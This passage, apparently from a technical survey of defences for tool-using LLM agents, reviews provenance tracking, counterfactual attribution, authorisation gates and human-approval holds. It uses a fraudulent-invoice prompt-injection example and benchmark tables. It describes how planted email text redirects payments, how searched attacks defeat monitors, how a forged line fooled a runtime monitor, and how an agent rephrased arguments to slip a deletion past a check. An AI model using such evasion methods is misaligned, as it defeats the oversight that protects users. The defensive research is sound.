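|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 65.0% | 72.7% | 1.06 |
| PiGuard, a trained classifier | 55.1% | 5.6% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 71.0% | 3.7% | 1.38 |

PiGuard stopped almost as many attacks as CausalArmor, but it lowered task completion by 18 percentage points, compared with less than three for CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues do not report completion rates under attack because the attacker often deleted information that any agent would need to finish the task.

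The AgentDojo tests used the benchmark's standard attack and two new ones, one imitating the preview notice and the other a database error. The ranges below cover all three attacks.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CausalArmor | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 56.3% | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% | 82.5% | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% |
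| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 86.6% | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% |

Kim and colleagues describe task completion as close to that of an undefended agent, which is a little generous for the two stronger models, whose completion rates fell by six or seven percentage points. Still, cleaning only the flagged spans was clearly better than cleaning everything. PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result, allowed about as few attacks as CausalArmor on Gemini 3 Pro but completed only 77.3% of tasks. It took 1.78 times as long as an undefended agent, while CausalArmor took 1.22 times as long.

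### Influence spread over several sources

Removing one span at a time works badly when two spans do the same job. Suppose the thief sends two emails, each telling the agent to pay 7731. If CausalArmor removes one, the other still leads the agent to the same call. The invented scores might be:

| Removed | Drop per token |
|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.30 |
| The first email | 0.05 |
| The second email | 0.05 |
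| Both emails | 1.00 |

The system flags neither email, although together they caused the payment. It would have to remove both at once to detect this. With ten untrusted spans, testing every pair would add 45 versions of the context, and testing every possible combination would take 1,023.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence too thinly for any one span to be flagged. They suggest testing groups of spans, for example with approximations to Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over many combinations. They doubt that such attacks are easy to write, because a consequential call usually needs one decisive trigger. In their AgentDojo examples, the attacker sets up the attack in several places, but the instruction to act is in a single tool result. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who splits an instruction into pieces, but less convincing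 for one who sends the whole instruction twice.

### Rerunning the agent on weakened text

Deleting the email removes the amount along with any planted instruction, so a large drop can mean either that the agent needed a fact or that it followed an instruction. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove only the instructions. It checks whether the user's task would still justify the call if outside text could supply facts but not direct the agent.

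AttriGuard keeps a second copy of everything the agent has read, which a language model rewrites to make it less commanding. The standard setting makes two changes:

- Structured data becomes ordinary sentences, because agents write tool calls in similar formats and may treat the data as something to execute.
- Text addressed to the reader becomes a report about the text. For example, an order to send a report becomes a remark that, according to the text, somebody ought to send it.

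A stricter setting also weakens claims that one step is necessary for another.

When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the same agent again on the rewritten copy. The second run keeps the agent's actual earlier actions, so the two runs don't differ for unrelated reasons. If the second run proposes the same function with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead. If only the function matches, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks any call that fails and tells the agent to return to the task.

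The agent never acts on the rewritten copy, because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues let the agent act on that copy in a test with GPT-4.1-mini, task completion fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

AttriGuard doesn't need probabilities, so it works with commercial models. In the invoice example, it would rewrite the order to ignore the directory as a statement that the email asks for this, and the second run would probably pay account 2046. The judge should then reject the payment to 7731. But the rewriting treats a false account number without an instruction as a fact, so the number would appear in both copies. Both runs would use it, and the payment would go through.

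He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user authorises outside text to fully determine an action or a critical argument, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file." An instruction to pay whichever account an invoice names is similar to these tasks. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either for this reason or because the attack involved no tool call.

On the remaining 882 cases, AttriGuard reduced the success of four fixed attacks to 0% in tests with four models. An agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67.4% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard, 57.6% with no defence and 38.0% with CaMeL. On Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard lowered completion from 59.8% to 54.4%. The loss was largest on long travel tasks, where the two runs more often differed by chance. The agent took about three times as long with AttriGuard as with no defence.

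He and colleagues then let an attacking program search for better wording. It knew how the defence worked, saw which calls the defence blocked, and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. These are the results on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success after search |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard, stricter setting | 0% | 6.6% |

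MELON also relies on a counterfactual, comparing the agent's decision with one made without the user's request. It stopped every fixed attack on these cases but failed on most of them when the attacks were found by search, so stopping all fixed attacks is weak evidence that methods of this kind are secure. CausalArmor's published tests include no such search, so I would be wary of reading its very low attack success rates on AgentDojo as better security than AttriGuard's 6.6%.

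The 6.6% represents four cases in which the attack succeeded, and 500 attempts per case produced no more. In all of AttriGuard's failures, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker's text only mentioned that more detailed information was available there, and the agent visited because this seemed useful for its task. The text contained no order to weaken, so the agent made the same visit in the second run.

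### Asking a model what supports the call

A system can also estimate dependence without changing the context. In one version of RTBAS, a language model reads the history and picks out the parts that the next call depends on. The other version uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The call then takes its label from the selected parts instead of the whole context, so a rent payment could keep its trusted label even after the agent had read the invoice email.

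This reduces over-tainting, but if the selection leaves out a part that mattered, that part's taint is lost. He and colleagues note that attention weights are also unavailable for most commercial models. They warn against asking the agent why it made a call, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction can invent a plausible reason. A separate judge is safer, though it may have to read the same planted text.

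She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, use a judge to look for evidence instead of influence. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, deals with agents that misunderstand an honest user, and they did not design it for prompt injection. In their example, a user asks the agent to request 30 dollars from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel money instead. Before a call that changes something outside the agent, ProvenanceGuard runs three tests:

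1. Is the tool relevant to the step that the agent is trying to complete?
2. Does each value that should come from the context have evidence there, and do the arguments fit the step?
3. Does the context leave only one reasonable action?

The second test skips text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. The third test hides the proposed call from the judge, because seeing the call might bias its verdict toward agreement. If any test fails, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call and can ask the user for clarification.

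She and her colleagues tried 11 language models as the judge and averaged the results. On 148 runs from Agent-SafetyBench that contained a misaligned action, meaning one that departed from what the user wanted, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%, while a judge with a simple prompt missed 44.3%. Most of these runs involved vague requests, which the third test is meant to catch. The difference was smaller on 62 runs from a second benchmark, WorkBench, where ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% and the simple prompt missed 32.4%. A single prompt that spelled out all three tests missed 14.7% on Agent-SafetyBench and 20.9% on WorkBench, so much of the improvement came from telling the judge what to look for.

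There is less evidence on false alarms. ProvenanceGuard intervened in 14.5% of runs that contained no misaligned action, compared with 10.9% for the simple prompt, but there were only 34 such runs. On 326 WorkBench runs in which the agent had made correct progress, ProvenanceGuard intervened in 13.0%, compared with 31.2% for the simple prompt.

For the invoice, the second test would accept 7731 because it counts any value from an earlier tool result as evidence. If the agent had also read the directory, the third test might catch the problem, because the context would contain two possible accounts and the judge should ask the user which to pay. The judge would ask the same question if the agent proposed 2046, since ProvenanceGuard doesn't rank the directory above the email.

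ProvenanceGuard would probably have more trouble with the dishonest supplier's demand for a second payment, because its first test takes the current step from the agent's own plan. If the email has already added "pay the supplier again" to that plan, the `pay` tool is relevant to the step. She et al. acknowledge that a mistaken plan can make a harmful call look justified.

### Tracing influence after the run

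A company may also want to find out later which source led to a payment. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which reads the log of a finished run and reports paths from sources to sinks. It can't stop the payment, but it can support an alert or an investigation.

NeuroTaint first looks for traces of a source in the arguments of the call. Where it can, it adds a random code to each source while the agent is running, and if the code turns up in a later call, the agent must have copied it. Otherwise it compares the wording of the source and the arguments, and then their meaning. It compares long documents in pieces, since a short planted passage has little effect on the overall meaning of a web page.

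If these comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint gives a language model two versions of the history, one with neutral text in place of the source. The model predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. This takes less computation than rerunning the agent, but the result is only a prediction, and its confidence figure comes from the same model.

NeuroTaint also saves labels alongside the agent's stored notes. An agent might save a confidential forecast on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday. When the agent retrieves the note, the label comes with it, so NeuroTaint can still trace the information to its original source.

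Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text should influence the sink. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of these flows, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

This comparison favours NeuroTaint because the scenarios contain the kinds of flow it was built to find, while FIDES is designed to enforce rules during a run. The tested version of FIDES raised 106 false alarms because it treated a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of influence. It also reported nothing in four of the frameworks, which looks more like a set-up problem than a failure to recognise influence. Without those four, its F1 would be about 0.58, still well below NeuroTaint's. On two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the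 systems scored almost the same, although those benchmarks label unsafe actions instead of flows.

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. In ten of them, repeated paraphrasing or storage had left too little of the original text to recognise. Most of its 16 false alarms involved calls that shared a topic with an untrusted source or contained facts the model could have known already. If an agent writes a true statement that also appears on an untrusted web page, the log may not show where the agent got it.

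### What an estimate can guarantee

FIDES prevents an untrusted email from determining which payment an agent makes, however the attacker words it, if the labels and the policy are correct. The methods in this section can't guarantee this because they depend on how language models respond to particular text.

Kim and colleagues do prove a bound for CausalArmor, but it has conditions:

```
P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))
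```

T is the number of steps in the task, and M is the number of harmful calls available. β (beta) is the agent's preference, in log-probability, for the right call over a harmful one when the cleaned text is absent. γ (gamma) is how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps and 5 harmful calls, a combined margin (β + γ) of 10 limits the chance of a successful attack to about 0.2%. A margin of 5 gives a limit of 34%, and a margin of 3 gives a limit above 100%, which is uninformative.

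The proof assumes that β and γ are both positive at every step. For γ, this means assuming that the cleaning worked. If CausalArmor doesn't flag the email, there is no cleaned text and γ is zero, so the assumption fails for the attacks that the detector misses. As indirect evidence for their assumptions, Kim and colleagues report that strong agents usually complete their tasks when there is no attack and that flagged spans lose most of their influence after cleaning. They did not estimate the size of the combined margin.

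Fixed labels aren't always reliable either, since a directory that suppliers can edit might have the wrong label. But a person can inspect and correct that label, while nobody can list all the emails that might mislead a proxy model or a judge.

Labels and estimates fail in different cases, which is a good reason to use both. A rule that the account must come from the directory stops a payment to 7731 regardless of the email's wording or how many copies arrive. That rule allows the dishonest supplier's second payment, but deleting the email would probably show that the agent had no other reason to pay again. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend running CausalArmor alongside tight limits on tools and user confirmation for high-risk actions.

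## What decides whether the action runs, raises an alert, waits or is refused?

To decide what to do with a call, the software needs a record of origins, a rating of the damage the call could do, and a rule about which origins are acceptable at that rating. The invoice email is equally untrusted whether the agent uses it to search a calendar or to send 4,200 dollars, but only the payment is worth interrupting somebody for.

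### Rating the damage

Kolluri and colleagues sort each tool in advance into one of three groups. Consequential tools, such as `pay`, change something that matters. Egress tools, such as email, send data to other people. The remaining tools, such as a calendar search, do neither, and their calls always run.

These groups don't distinguish a $4 payment from a $400,000 one. A company may therefore want to rate each call by whether the action can be reversed, how far its effects reach, how much money moves and what secrets could leak. The table gives invented ratings for calls the invoice agent might propose.

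| Proposed call | Reversible? | Reach | Money | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes | The user | None | None |
| Forward the invoice to a colleague | No | One colleague | None | The invoice |
| Pay 4,200 dollars | Perhaps not | One supplier | 4,200 dollars | The memo |
| Change the supplier's account in the directory | Yes | Every later payment to the supplier | All of those payments | None |

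The directory edit shows why reach matters. Somebody in finance could correct the entry in a minute, but until then every payment to the supplier would go to the wrong account and still pass the provenance check.

Published systems cover parts of this rating. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control system that records a "blast radius" for each proposed action. In its example, deploying a payments service to production affects a whole environment. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine kinds of harm, including exposed credentials, irreversible deletion and tampering with the defence itself. The paper uses this list to classify attacks, while its system separately caps single payments and total spending.

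The rating determines how trustworthy the origins must be, so a calendar search may depend on any email but a payment may not. It also determines the response when the origins fall short. For example, the software might log a suspicious draft but hold a suspicious payment. A company can set these rules by category or give each call a severity score with a threshold.

### Two rules for labels

Kolluri and colleagues use two policies to connect the ratings to the labels:

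```
trusted action:  label(context) = T,
                 and label(x) = T for each argument x that must be trusted

permitted flow:  recipients ⊆ readers(data)
```

The trusted action policy allows a call only if the agent decided to make it in a trusted context. The permitted flow policy allows a call that sends data if every recipient is already allowed to read that data, whether or not the context is trusted. Calls to consequential tools must satisfy the trusted action policy, while calls to egress tools can satisfy either. If a call fails, the software blocks it or passes it to a person.

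In the invoice example, suppose a colleague in finance is allowed to read both the directory and the email, and the policy requires a trusted account number but not a trusted amount.

| Call | Context | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 2046, with the email hidden from the planner | T | Passes | Not used | Runs |
| Pay 7731, with the email hidden from the planner | T | Fails on the account | Not used | Held |
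| Pay 2046 after reading the email | U | Fails | Not used | Held |
| Forward the invoice to the colleague after reading it | U | Fails | Passes | Runs |
| Send the directory to an outsider after reading the email | U | Fails | Fails | Held |
| Send the supplier its own directory entry, at the user's request | T | Passes | Fails | Runs |

The last row is why egress tools need to satisfy only one of the two policies. A user may decide to share private data with someone who could not otherwise read it, but a stranger's email should not be able to cause the agent to share it. The leak in ForcedLeak would have failed both policies, since the agent had read a stranger's form and the outside server was not authorized to read the customers' addresses.

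Permitted flow protects only secrecy. A planted instruction could make the agent tell the colleague in finance that the supplier has changed banks. The policy would let the message through because the colleague is allowed to read everything in it, and the colleague might then pay the thief. Kolluri and colleagues consider the two policies sufficient for most practical uses, but a company whose staff act on internal messages might still want to require trusted action for them.

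### Which source may settle which field

A source can be trustworthy on one matter and have no authority on another. The supplier directory should determine the account number but not whether to pay this month. PACT addresses part of this problem by setting different requirements for each argument of a call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) extends the idea to the decision to make the call and to the call's effect.

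The paper calls the underlying failure "authority laundering", which happens when a value that should serve only as evidence is used to select or approve an action. In its example, an agent may use the log of an automated software test to find the file that failed, but text in the log should not determine which command runs on the production database or whether a change is marked as approved.

The system, CXI, has a policy that marks certain fields of each call as protected. Untrusted text can fill a protected field only through a typed release, a value that trusted code has checked and cleared for that one field. For the invoice, a company could write code that takes 4,200 from the email, confirms it is a dollar amount below the limit, and clears it for `amount`. The agent could not reuse that release for `account`. The agent could attach the email's text to the payment record as a note,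 but if another agent later read the note, CXI would treat the text as untrusted again.

CXI applies two tests to each protected field:

1. Every source that influenced the choice of value must be one that the policy accepts for this field.
2. At least one of those sources must authorise the exact value.

An account number of 7731 fails the first test because the email influenced it. A number that the model made up could pass the first test, but it would fail the second because no source supports it.

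The call itself needs a single-use capability that specifies the tool, the operation, a budget and an expiry time. Hardy proposed similar tokens for the compiler. A single-use capability could stop the dishonest supplier from getting a second payment. If the user's request creates one capability, the first payment uses it up, and the second call has none even though all its arguments are acceptable.

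A label on the text doesn't help much when an argument is a program. When an agent fixes a bug that a stranger reported, its patch has to depend on the stranger's report. CXI works out exactly what the patch would change in the current version of the code, and a trusted validator accepts or rejects that change. It rejects patches that disable automated checks or write secrets. If the code changes after validation, the authorisation lapses.

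*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* reports that no call ran without the required authority in 400 coding tasks. The agents completed 231 of the tasks. In 73 others the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 it authorised no effect, and in 35 the authorised change ran but did not complete the task. The gate was needed, because models proposed an unauthorised field 196 times in a separate set of 300 adversarial cases.

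A smaller test compared CXI with simplified alternatives on 20 attacks. CXI rejected all 20, while a version that tracked only the provenance of arguments rejected 12. Most of the difference came from attacks on the decision to call, such as forced retries, and from records swapped between actions. The simplified version is not PACT itself, so the result supports checking more than argument provenance but doesn't rank CXI against PACT.

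The zero escapes show only that the gate applied its policies correctly, because a call counts as an escape only if it runs without authority under the policy. If a company's policy let the email determine the account number, the payment to 7731 would count as authorised. Policy mistakes like this are easy to make. An audit of CXI's own policies for 24 sinks found 18 problems, including fields that accepted approval in ordinary prose.

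### Deriving authority from the user's request

Writing a policy for every field takes work, and a fixed policy can't cover every task. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) have a language model write the policy for each task. Their system, AuthGraph, gives a planner only the user's request and the list of tools. The planner lists the expected calls and names the source that must supply each sensitive argument. As with CaMeL's planner, no email or web page can influence what it writes.

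AuthGraph then builds a second graph from what the agent actually does and compares the two. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. A planted passage in a hotel listing tells the agent to use a false flight code and to visit a website. The comparison has three layers:

1. Once the agent has finished the expected steps, ordinary code blocks any further call to a tool outside the authorised set.
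2. If the agent calls an unexpected tool earlier, a language model judges whether the step is a reasonable addition. Checking the calendar passes, but visiting the website does not.
3. If the tool is acceptable, AuthGraph looks for each sensitive value in the results of the tool that the plan named. The false flight code appears in the hotel results but not in the flight results, so AuthGraph blocks the booking. When it can't find the exact text, a language model judges whether the value came from the right source.

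A good plan for the invoice would take the account from the directory and the amount from the email. But the planner might list the email as the source of both, since invoices normally print an account number, and then 7731 would pass. Isolation keeps attackers away from the plan, but the plan can still be wrong, so a company that knows its directory is authoritative should itself write the rule that accounts must come from there.

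Some tasks, such as replying to urgent emails, require the agent to read before it can plan. The planner can mark a step where it will read the results and add more calls, using only tools it listed in advance. An attacker who controls those results can influence the added calls, but only within that list.

Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

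| Benchmark and model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AuthGraph | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, AuthGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% | 1% | 79% | 76% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 17% | 1% | 73% | 69% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% | 2% | 53% | 51% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 52% | 2% | 50% | 37% |

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, probably because it must write its whole program before it reads anything. AuthGraph's results are much better, though the weaker model completed about a quarter fewer tasks with it. The attacks came from the benchmarks, so the figures don't show how AuthGraph would do against an attacker who tailored text to the language model in the second layer.

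On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success rose from 1% to 21% when Wang and colleagues removed AuthGraph's check on tool names, and to 18% when they removed its check on where values came from. Like the label systems, AuthGraph doesn't protect against an attacker who corrupts the authoritative source itself.

### Five possible responses

When a call fails its check, the software can respond in several ways. From mildest to most severe, they are:

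| Response | What happens | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The call runs and the software records the failure | The possible harm is small, or the company is trying out a new rule |
| Alert | The call runs and a person receives a notice | Somebody can undo the damage if they hear of it soon |
| Clean and retry | The software removes suspected instructions and the agent proposes a new call | The text probably contains a planted instruction, but the user's task is still valid |
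| Hold | The call waits for a decision | The harm could be serious and a person can find out something the software doesn't know |
| Refuse | The call does not run | The company never allows the action, or nobody is available to decide |

Logging decisions without enforcing them is a good way to start. Faramesh has a shadow mode that does this for every decision, so before a company enforces a rule, it can count how many payments the rule would have held.

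An alert gives much weaker protection than blocking the call. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 business scenarios on two agent platforms. On the platform that only recorded findings, the agent called the targeted tool with the targeted recipient in all 12. On the platform that could block calls, the agent did so in two, and one of those was a legitimate message. The platforms differed in other ways too, so blocking may not explain the whole gap.

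Cleaning and retrying, as CausalArmor does, suits an email containing an instruction to ignore the directory. A hold is better for an email that only gives the wrong account number, because someone in finance can phone the supplier on a number the company already has. Refusing the payment would leave the supplier unpaid if it really had changed banks.

Refusal suits actions that there is never a good reason to allow, such as sending a password to an outside address. It is also the sensible default when the provenance record is incomplete. CXI refuses any call whose provenance is unknown or out of date, because otherwise an attacker could get a call through by damaging its provenance record.

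### What happens during a hold

Faramesh has three outcomes: permit, defer and deny. Defer is its name for a hold. If the invoice agent proposes a payment to 7731, the sequence might be as follows:

1. **Standardise.** The software converts the proposed call to a fixed format, so that differently worded requests for the same action look identical. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes.
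2. **Evaluate.** It tests the action against the company's policy and the current state of the system, such as how much the agent has spent today. The result is defer.
3. **Suspend.** It stores the action and its hash. No request goes to the bank.
4. **Notify.** It tells a reviewer. Fatmi leaves the choice of reviewer and the design of the screen to the company.
5. **Decide or time out.** The reviewer approves or rejects the payment, or the time limit passes.
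6. **Evaluate again.** An approval becomes part of the system's state, and the software runs the same test as before with this new information.
7. **Execute.** If the result is now permit, the software issues a signed permit for that hash. The payment tool checks the permit and pays.

The software evaluates the payment again after approval because circumstances can change during the hold. By the time a reviewer approves the invoice on Monday, the agent may have reached its spending limit, or the company may have banned payments to that account after a fraud warning. The approval is only one input to the second evaluation, so the software can still deny the payment. It also denies the payment if the evaluation hits an error or the policy is missing.

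Fatmi tested the mechanism with artificial workloads on one computer. When 500 processes waited on the same held action, all of them received the same decision. No action ran twice in a test with a million duplicate requests. The results on bypasses are less clear. One table lists tens of thousands of attempts to run actions without a valid permit, none of which succeeded. But in normal operation coverage was only 99.93%, which by Fatmi's definition means that about seven execution attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid permit. He attributes the gap to faults introduced deliberately in the test, but that doesn't fully explain how those actions ran.

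### What an approval should cover

Suppose a reviewer approves a payment of 4,200 dollars to account 2046. If the approval covered "the supplier payment" in general, text the agent read afterwards could lead it to change the account to 7731 and use the same approval. Tying the approval to a hash of the exact arguments prevents this, because changing the account produces a different hash, which needs a new decision.

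Approvals also need to expire, because the facts behind them can change. For example, the reviewer may check the account against the directory on Friday, and finance may correct the directory on Monday. Faramesh permits can include a time window, after which the software must evaluate the action again. An operator can also revoke a permit before anyone uses it.

If an approval could be reused, the dishonest supplier could collect the same payment repeatedly. The software must therefore check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the request could both pass the check and go through. An endorsement, by contrast, covers a piece of data and can support many later calls.

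Single use can make a legitimate repeat look like a duplicate. Next month's invoice may also be for 4,200 dollars, payable to 2046, with the memo "Monthly invoice". If nothing else in the stored action differs, the two actions will have the same hash. CXI avoids this by giving each action its own one-time number, and a company could also put the invoice number in the memo.

A used approval also does not prove that the bank paid exactly once. If the connection drops after the software uses the approval, the company may not know whether the transfer went through, and trying again could pay twice. CXI does not guarantee exactly-once payment on its own, because the bank has to recognise the repeated request.

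### AGATE

AGATE combines approvals of this kind with a record of where data came from. It checks separately whether somebody authorised the call and whether the data in it may go to its destination. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a maintenance guide contains an instruction for an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is really the server's password, and permission to update the record does not cover publishing it.

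Authority comes from grants. The operator, whoever runs the agent for the company, can issue a grant in advance for certain tools, with optional limits on the target, the amount, the total spent and the number of uses. A user's approval can also create a grant, which covers only the exact arguments approved. By default, a grant created this way lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. AGATE accepts approvals only from the approval system, so an email or saved note containing "the user has already agreed" has no effect.

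To check the data, AGATE registers sources as the agent reads them. It stores file paths and fingerprints of stretches of text (12 characters long in the tested version). When the agent proposes a call that would cross a protected boundary, such as sending data outside the company, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with these fingerprints. If a match breaks the operator's rules, the call is refused, even if a grant covers it.

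An effect ledger groups calls by what they act on, such as the file they write to or the web address they contact, and requires fresh approval when a target repeats. This partly offsets the default of three uses per grant, which is a lot for payments. The second payment to the supplier would have the same target as the first, so a person would have to approve it even if the grant had uses left.

All these decisions follow fixed rules and don't involve a language model. If nobody is available to approve a call, AGATE refuses it and saves it for the operator. One weakness is that a grant limited to certain recipients allows a message if any one recipient matches, so a message to an approved address could also go to an attacker's.

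Each of the evaluation's 153 attack-chain records describes an attack that Zhang and colleagues ran and whether the agent carried it out or refused. Many of these runs didn't use AGATE, so the total isn't a count of attacks that AGATE stopped. In one batch, where the wording made the attack fairly plain, agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs. In another, where the attack looked like routine work, they did so in 23 of 52. The batches used different scenarios, so the wording may not explain the difference.

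Zhang and colleagues varied how many tools the operator allowed in advance in the 12 business scenarios. AGATE refused five times for lack of authority when the operator broadly allowed 22 tools, and 11 times when the operator allowed none. In one scenario, a planted note claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. When the operator allowed no tools, AGATE refused the refund call because no grant existed. Broad permission for the refund tool would have satisfied that check, leaving only the check on data.

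AGATE's check on data also refused at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five happened because the agent legitimately reused text from a file, two came from misleading matches on file names, and one correctly followed the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. They removed four other false alarms by ignoring a command's description, which often repeats text the agent has just read, and scanning only the parts the tool would use.

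Matching text can also miss a harmful call. In a mailbox-cleaning scenario, a forged note claimed that the agent had standing permission to delete messages permanently. AGATE refused a call because its contents matched a registered source. The agent then rewrote the arguments and called the deletion tool again. AGATE found no match and let the call through to the simulated mailbox.

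## Which harmful actions does the check miss?

AGATE allowed the mailbox deletion because its record no longer connected the call to the forged note. With a better record, it would have blocked the deletion. But a check with a complete and accurate record can still allow a harmful action, because the record describes only where the inputs came from.

| Cause | Example with the invoice | Proposed repair | Could a better record fix it? |
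|---|---|---|---|
| The record is false | A line in the email looks like a directory entry, so the check treats 7731 as a known account | Accept only accounts that a directory lookup returned | Yes |
| Influence leaves no record | The agent learns something from a refused call and reveals it in a later message | Record refusals as well | Partly |
| An acceptable source supplies false content | The email overstates the amount but stays under the limit | Compare the amount with the purchase order | No |
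| Somebody has compromised a trusted source | A thief changes the supplier's account in the directory | Confirm changes before relying on them | Only if the record includes the change |
| The model makes a mistake | The agent pays a different supplier with a similar name | Compare the action with the user's request | No |

### False records

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a monitor that reads the log of an agent's calls and reports any call that breaks a rule. The rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring an approval before every payment. The researchers replayed recorded runs instead of running agents themselves. The recordings came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which calls that look ordinary individually cause harm together.

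The initial five general rules require approval before an agent deletes something, turns off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a setting. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the rules fired there on every call of a type they cover.

The monitor decides a call's type from words in the tool's name. Kekatos and colleagues tried four ways of assigning types, and detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%. The benign firing rate (BFR), the share of attack-free runs in which at least one rule fires, ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. BFR indicates how often the rules might interrupt harmless work, but it doesn't measure failed tasks, because nobody reran the agents with the calls blocked.

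A record can be wrong even without an attacker. The monitor's first list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also appears in "Slack". So 595 calls that added or removed Slack users counted as approvals, and each one switched off the rules for the rest of its run. Correcting this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

Kekatos and colleagues then wrote a provenance rule for payments that fires only if the account has not appeared in a sender or recipient field earlier in the log. On the banking tasks, this lowered BFR from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email fires if the recipient has never appeared in a contact field.

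Both rules accepted any text in the right format, including text an attacker could write. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line that presented the attacker's account as a known one, the monitor withdrew its warning in 94% of the 403 banking attacks it had caught. The same method worked in 99% of the 203 email attacks. The line only had to affect the monitor, so a model that resists planted instructions would offer no protection.

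The hardened rule accepts an account only if it was returned by a lookup the agent actually made. It blocked every planted line without changing detection or BFR. The original and hardened rules give identical results when nobody attacks the log, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the original rule's weakness.

The hardened rule has only been shown to work against this kind of planted line. Kekatos and colleagues say it would fail against an attacker who could forge a lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. A company would also have to choose which lookups count. If inbox searches counted, the rule might accept 7731, because the invoice email is a genuine answer to an inbox search.

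Labels can also change on their way between agents. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a compromised relay that attaches a trusted label to untrusted data. In its design, the software that runs the tools stores each result with a signed record of its origin and gives the agents only a reference number. Before a consequential call, the software looks up the recorded origin. The relay can't alter the record, but it can still pass on the wrong reference.

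### Influence outside the record

Attackers can spread influence over several texts so that no single text appears responsible. They can also use the check's refusals to leak information. Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent request a confidential file, and the check blocks the request. If the refusal mentions permissions, the agent learns that the file exists and can say so in an email. The email contains nothing from the file, so taint tracking finds no connection between them.

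*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) proposes ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor) to close this gap. ARM keeps a graph whose nodes are tool calls, their results, individual fields within results, and refused calls. Edges link each result to the call that produced it and to any later call that uses it. As in PACT, the lowest trust level among the inputs applies, however many steps back those inputs are.

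When ARM refuses a call, it adds an edge from the refused call to the next call the agent proposes. The edge is called counterfactual because the next call might have been different without the refusal. ARM refuses any call that such an edge leads to, and any call whose trust level is too low.

Chinaei tested ARM on three scenarios:

1. The agent tries to read a protected file and then sends a message revealing that it exists. The counterfactual edge connects the two calls.
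2. The agent passes text from an untrusted email through a formatting tool and sends the result. ARM follows the edges back to the email.
3. A contact record contains a trusted name and an untrusted address, and the agent writes to the address. ARM has a separate label for each field.

ARM stopped all three attacks, while a simpler check stopped none. This is weak evidence, because the simpler check verified only that a value had appeared earlier in the log, so it would accept an attacker's address as soon as the agent had read it. FIDES already labels fields separately and carries labels from one tool to the next, so only the first scenario tests something FIDES lacks.

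Chinaei wrote each scenario so that one feature of ARM would determine the result. The scenarios show that those features work as designed, but they do not measure how many real attacks ARM would stop. The tests did not use a language model, and Chinaei did not measure false alarms.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose ARM refuses a payment to 7731 and the agent responds sensibly by looking up the supplier in the directory. ARM would refuse the lookup because it immediately followed a refusal. The published algorithm then records the lookup as another refused call, and it isn't clear how the agent could resume its work.

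Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can stop harmless calls and can miss leaks that come several steps later. Better tracking only partly solves this. The software can record every refusal, but it can't determine which later decisions the model based on that refusal. Treating everything after a refusal as suspect would bring back over-tainting.

### Accurate origins, false content

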